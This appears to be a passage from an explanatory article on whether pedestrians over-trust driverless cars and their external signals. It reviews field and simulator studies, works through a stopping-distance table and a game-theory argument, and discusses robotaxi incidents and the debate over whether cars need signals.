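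The car began to brake seven metres from the pedestrian and stopped four metres away. Stopping from 20 kilometres an hour within three metres takes about 1.1 seconds. If the car stopped that quickly, the average participant set off after it had stopped, with or without the signal, and the band only shortened their hesitation in front of a stationary car. The stop may have taken longer, because the driver used regenerative braking, which normally slows a car more gently than this. Either way, the decision was much easier than in Leeds, where the car with the false light never slowed.

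Loew and colleagues also note that participants could have learned to cross regardless of the signal, since the car always stopped. In the interviews, 21 of 29 people said they had always felt informed about what the car would do next. Sixteen people gave the car's braking as a reason and 11 gave the signal.

Forke, Fröhlich and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Headless Rider*, tested a display on scheduled automated shuttle buses in a residential district of Vienna, with an operator on board. In August 2020, 30 people aged 23 to 72 walked 500 metres along the route and back, crossing the road four times each way. The display was off in one direction and on in the other. For half of the participants, it showed an icon of the road user the bus had detected. For the rest, it also showed text when the bus braked or started.

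Safety ratings were the same with and without the display. In interviews, 14 people said the display had made them feel safer, 14 noticed no change and two felt less safe. Those two had seen it indicate braking, or show a pedestrian, while the bus seemed to keep its speed or accelerate.

Some of the added feeling of safety had a weak basis. The icons came from cameras and software that the researchers had installed for the study, and the system that drove the bus did not use them. A pedestrian icon therefore showed only that the extra cameras had detected someone. One participant nevertheless described the good feeling that the bus had perceived them. The bus may well have done so with its own laser sensors, but the icon did not show that it had.

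The text about braking had a firmer basis, because a motion sensor triggered it only when the bus slowed noticeably. It meant only that the bus was braking, but one participant said that with the display "I know that it brakes for me and that I can go". This misreading did no harm on a quiet route with a slow bus.

The newest field results come from a campus of Chemnitz University of Technology. In July and August 2026, researchers presented a shuttle to pedestrians as automated, driven by a person or controlled remotely, and varied its speed. According to *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), an announcement on the German science news service idw, people generally found the encounters safe and comfortable, though slightly less so at higher speeds. The stated driving mode made no significant difference. In a second study, how the shuttle braked and where it stopped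 substantially influenced people's experience of the encounter.

These first results do not include participant numbers, so readers cannot tell how small an effect of driving mode the researchers could have detected. If the finding holds, early, gentle braking will matter more to people around a slow shuttle than a lamp that shows only the driving mode. Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023) found in an earlier crosswalk test with a real driverless car, reported in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, that pedestrians felt safer when an external display came with gentle braking.

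### How far simulator results carry over

Pedestrians on a busy street may not notice a car's signal. De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, describe a 2019 study by Cefkin and colleagues in which pedestrians in real traffic often overlooked a light strip on the car. In a 2018 study by Shutko and colleagues, people did not look at an apparently driverless car more often when it had a signal. Simulators that show one car on an empty street therefore probably overstate how much a signal helps and how much a false one harms, at least while signals are new. Cefkin's participants expected to pay more attention once they were used to the lights.

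In the longest trial that de Winter and Dodou describe, Monzel and colleagues (2021) fitted 102 vehicles at an airport with a front brake light for three and a half months. The 197 staff surveyed about the light reported good experiences more often than bad ones (averages of 3.35 and 1.99 on a scale from 1, never, to 5, very often). These ratings show that staff liked the light, but not whether they stepped out more readily in front of vehicles that had it.

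People may also be more careful in a headset than on the street. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a comparison by Angulo and colleagues (2023), who observed 153 pedestrians at a Virginia crossing without traffic lights and tested 49 people in virtual reality. The critical gap, the gap in traffic that people accept as often as they reject, was 5.12 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in the headset. Walking speeds did not differ significantly.

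The comparison doesn't help much to explain the result from Leeds, where 36% of people stepped out when shown the false light, although they had only 2.8 seconds. Most pedestrians would not step into such a short gap, indoors or outdoors, unless something persuaded them that the car would stop.

In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), Gui, Li and colleagues tested AI "personas", or simulated participants, as a cheaper substitute for people in field tests. Twenty people in Japan first crossed in front of a real self-driving car, which travelled at up to 20 kilometres an hour in a closed area. The car had a red or green light strip, animated eyes or no signal. The researchers then showed videos to 20 personas modelled on the same people. Average crossing times were close, at 5.25 seconds for the people and 5.07 for the personas, but the personas varied less and were overconfident. This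 makes them a poor tool for studying over-trust, which shows up in the minority who step out when others wait.

None of these field studies deliberately showed pedestrians a false yielding signal, which could have led to someone being hit. Researchers could test one fairly safely at walking pace, with a hidden driver ready to brake, but people have so much time to react at that speed that the test would be of little use for predicting what would happen with a car at 50 kilometres an hour.

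### Stepping out because the car always stops

Pedestrians can trust a driverless car too much even without a signal. In September 2026 a video showed a man hiding behind a pole and then jumping into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. He then ran alongside the car, crossed back into the road and made two similar attempts, although he stayed off the road in the last one. Carscoops' *PSA*, a warning to readers, reports that the car stopped every time. A Jeep got stuck behind it and had to change lanes.

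He was not the first person to test a driverless car this way. Herger (2026) recalls in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* that Kyle Vogt, founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, had a series of videos of people jumping in front of autonomous cars to test them, some of them late at night and possibly drunk. These videos show that people do this, but not how often.

The man seems to have been testing the car more than trusting it. Still, nobody who thought the car was likely to fail would run this test, and a few stops are weak evidence that the car is reliable. By Laplace's rule, three stops out of three imply an 80% chance of a fourth. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 stops in a row.

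Game theory suggests that cautious cars will lead to more of this. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing first, gets 0 by waiting and loses 1,000 if a car hits her. If human drivers fail to stop for her once in 20 times, stepping out is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −49, so she waits. If she knows a driverless car will always stop, because its software ranks a short delay above a collision, stepping out is worth 1 and she goes every time. Human drivers deter pedestrians partly because they may be distracted or aggressive.

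*Interaction between automated vehicles and other road users* (Wintersberger, Löcken and Dey, 2024) summarises a study by Şahin, Hemesath and Boll in which people played a virtual reality game with money at stake. They jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles, depending on the risk. The belief that driverless cars always stop or slow down also contributed to some of the collisions in the experiment with linked signals. But players lose far less in a virtual collision than 1,000 times what they gain by crossing, so both experiments make stepping out more attractive than it is on a street.

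Many pedestrians on real streets do not notice what kind of car is coming, which weakens the argument that they will exploit the caution of driverless cars. De Winter and Dodou cite a 2019 study by Moore and colleagues in which pedestrians hardly changed the way they walked even when the driver's seat was empty.

Carmakers have considered how to restore some deterrence without making cars dangerous. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch describe a General Motors patent for responding to deliberate interference by pedestrians and others. Depending on the risk, the car could first warn them with lights and sound, then change its route or notify the authorities. In the game, these responses reduce what a pedestrian gains by stepping out but don't change the injury from being hit.

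### What the belief leaves out

The game treats the chance that the car stops as a property of the car. It also depends on how far away the car is when the pedestrian steps out. A car that travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then slows at a constant rate a needs this distance to stop:

distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

The table is calculated for a car that reacts in half a second and slows at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one. The last two columns show how fast the car would be going when it reached a person who stepped into its path 10 metres ahead.

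| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet | Impact speed at 10 m, dry | Impact speed at 10 m, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4.7 m | 5.9 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 30 km/h | 8.5 m | 11.1 m | stops in time | 12 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 13.3 m | 17.9 m | 26 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 19.0 m | 26.2 m | 43 km/h | 46 km/h |

A pedestrian who has often stepped out 10 metres in front of driverless cars travelling at 20 or 30 kilometres an hour on dry days has seen them stop every time. At 50, the car would hit the same pedestrian at 43 kilometres an hour, even if its software worked perfectly. A pedestrian hidden from the car is in more danger, because its half-second reaction time starts only when it detects them. At 50 kilometres an hour, each further half-second of delay adds seven metres to the stopping distance.

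Sudden stops can also hurt other people. Mogg (2026) reports in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that hard braking has injured test drivers at the two companies, which both run robotaxis in the United States. A driver following too closely may also fail to stop, a danger the pedestrian in front is unlikely to think about.

People can disagree about whether a car nearly hit someone. In late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell on a crosswalk in San Francisco as a Waymo approached. Her father said the car stopped within 13 feet (four metres) of her and nearly ran her over, while Waymo said it would not have hit her, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*. The distance doesn't show who was right, because the test car in Munich also stopped four metres from pedestrians when it yielded normally.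 That depends on how hard the Waymo had to brake and whether it could have braked harder, which its recorded data should show.

Waymo's figures suggest that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) discusses this alongside a CNN investigation that described close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A pedestrian may be right to trust these cars more than human drivers on average but wrong to believe that they always stop.

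The exceptions may be hard for a pedestrian to foresee. In August 2026 Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. That month, a Tesla robotaxi boxed in by bollards drove through them, according to Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026). An observer could not have predicted this from watching the car stop for people all day.

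The clearest counterexample to the belief that driverless cars will stop for pedestrians is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian, the first known death of this kind. Tran and colleagues describe the causes as technical and procedural, so the car's failure to stop did not depend on a misleading signal.

### What operating robotaxis show

Few robotaxis tell pedestrians that they are yielding. Tran and colleagues combined the research literature with company material and press reports up to 2025.

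| Operator | Documented external signals |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Roof-mounted LED domes, which at first helped riders find their car; by 2023 also yellow and green symbols warning of people crossing or getting in and out, messages to cyclists about opening doors, and spoken alerts for emergency crews; reversing beeps from 2025 |
| Zoox | Coloured lights and ordinary turn signals |
| WeRide | A conventional horn, used according to local custom |
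| Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai | No widely used signal documented; pedestrians rely on the car's movement |

Waymo's crossing symbol raises the problem of whom a signal is meant for. Even when it correctly warns others that somebody is crossing, a second pedestrian at the kerb could take it as a sign that the car has detected them too. None of the studies described here tested whether pedestrians interpret it this way.

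Few robotaxis use external signals, so most pedestrians who over-trust them today probably learned to do so from the cars' movement or from what they have heard about them. Removing the lights would do little to reduce that over-trust. The scarcity of signals doesn't show that they are unnecessary, because companies also have to consider cost, reliability and the rules on vehicle lighting.

### The dispute over whether cars need signals

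De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against external signals and five in favour. Sceptics argue that pedestrians already rely on how a vehicle moves and cross without gestures from drivers, whom they often cannot see at night or behind a reflecting windscreen. The best evidence for this view is that signalling was rare in the 701 encounters Lee and colleagues observed, and that pedestrians in Moore's study behaved as usual when they could see no driver.

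The other two objections are that the signals are inconsistent and ambiguous, and that they may distract pedestrians or make them over-reliant. Designers had proposed 70 signals by mid-2019, with no agreement on colour or on whether to use text, and people have disagreed about whether "GO" or a red lamp was an instruction to them or a description of the car. The main evidence for distraction and over-reliance is the Leeds experiment.

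The strongest experimental result in favour of signals comes from de Clercq and colleagues (2019). Participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of a car that began to brake 35 metres away. Signals made them feel safe earlier, and the effect was largest when the signal came on at 50 metres, before the car braked. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance", because a human driver has few ways to announce a stop in advance. As in Leeds, though, when the light comes on this early, pedestrians cannot yet check it against the car's movement.

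Supporters can also point to injuries. In a 2012 analysis by Habibovic and Davidsson of 56 crashes at European junctions, 20 involving pedestrians and 36 involving cyclists, the injured person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation in 36 of the 56 cases. Movement cues had evidently not been enough. But some of these people had over-trusted a human driver, wrongly assuming that the driver had seen them and would adjust. A light on the car would have helped them only if it stayed dark when the car had not detected them. A sample of crashes also leaves out the many crossings in which people judged the movement correctly.

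The popularity of external signals is weaker evidence of their value. In de Clercq's experiment, 23 of 28 participants ranked the car without a signal last. In Vienna, 17 of 30 people called external communication necessary and another eight called it helpful, although their safety ratings had not changed.

A 2022 online study by Onkhar and colleagues found that a driver's gaze made people more willing to cross mainly when the car was slowing or waiting. It had no effect when the car was far away, and people did not want to cross in front of a car that was driving off, even if the driver looked at them. This suggests that a signal replacing eye contact would be most useful at low speed and close range, where a mistake also does the least harm.

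Tran and colleagues ask whether ten years of research have brought the two sides together. They find agreement that pedestrians need some form of interaction with the car, and that messages should describe the vehicle instead of instructing people. Researchers still disagree about whether the car's movement is enough, so the paper proposes asking when a signal is needed, for whom and in what form. It cites audible signals at pedestrian crossings as a precedent. Organisations of blind people in the United States once disagreed about whether these were necessary, and later debated where to install them.

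The comparison makes a compromise plausible, such as a signal for narrow streets and for people who have trouble judging how a car is moving. It does not address misuse of the signal. A crossing signal also controls the traffic, while a light on a car only tells the pedestrian about one vehicle, which may not move as planned.

Tran and colleagues also describe a funnel, in which researchers explore many designs, companies adopt a few simple ones and regulators permit fewer still. They see this as converging on safe and usable signals. Yet researchers have mostly favoured signals that make the car's intention clear, while the national rules the review lists for driverless cars mainly cover lamps that show the driving mode, as the US proposal does. Regulators can specify and inspect such lamps more easily, but that doesn't show they help pedestrians more.

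The review also counts 163 publications on light-based designs but only 14 on problems such as malfunctions, misleading signals and over-trust. Tran and colleagues want fewer new prototypes and more long-term studies on public roads. Such studies could follow the same people from their first encounter with a robotaxi to their hundredth and record whether they still wait for the car to slow down before crossing.
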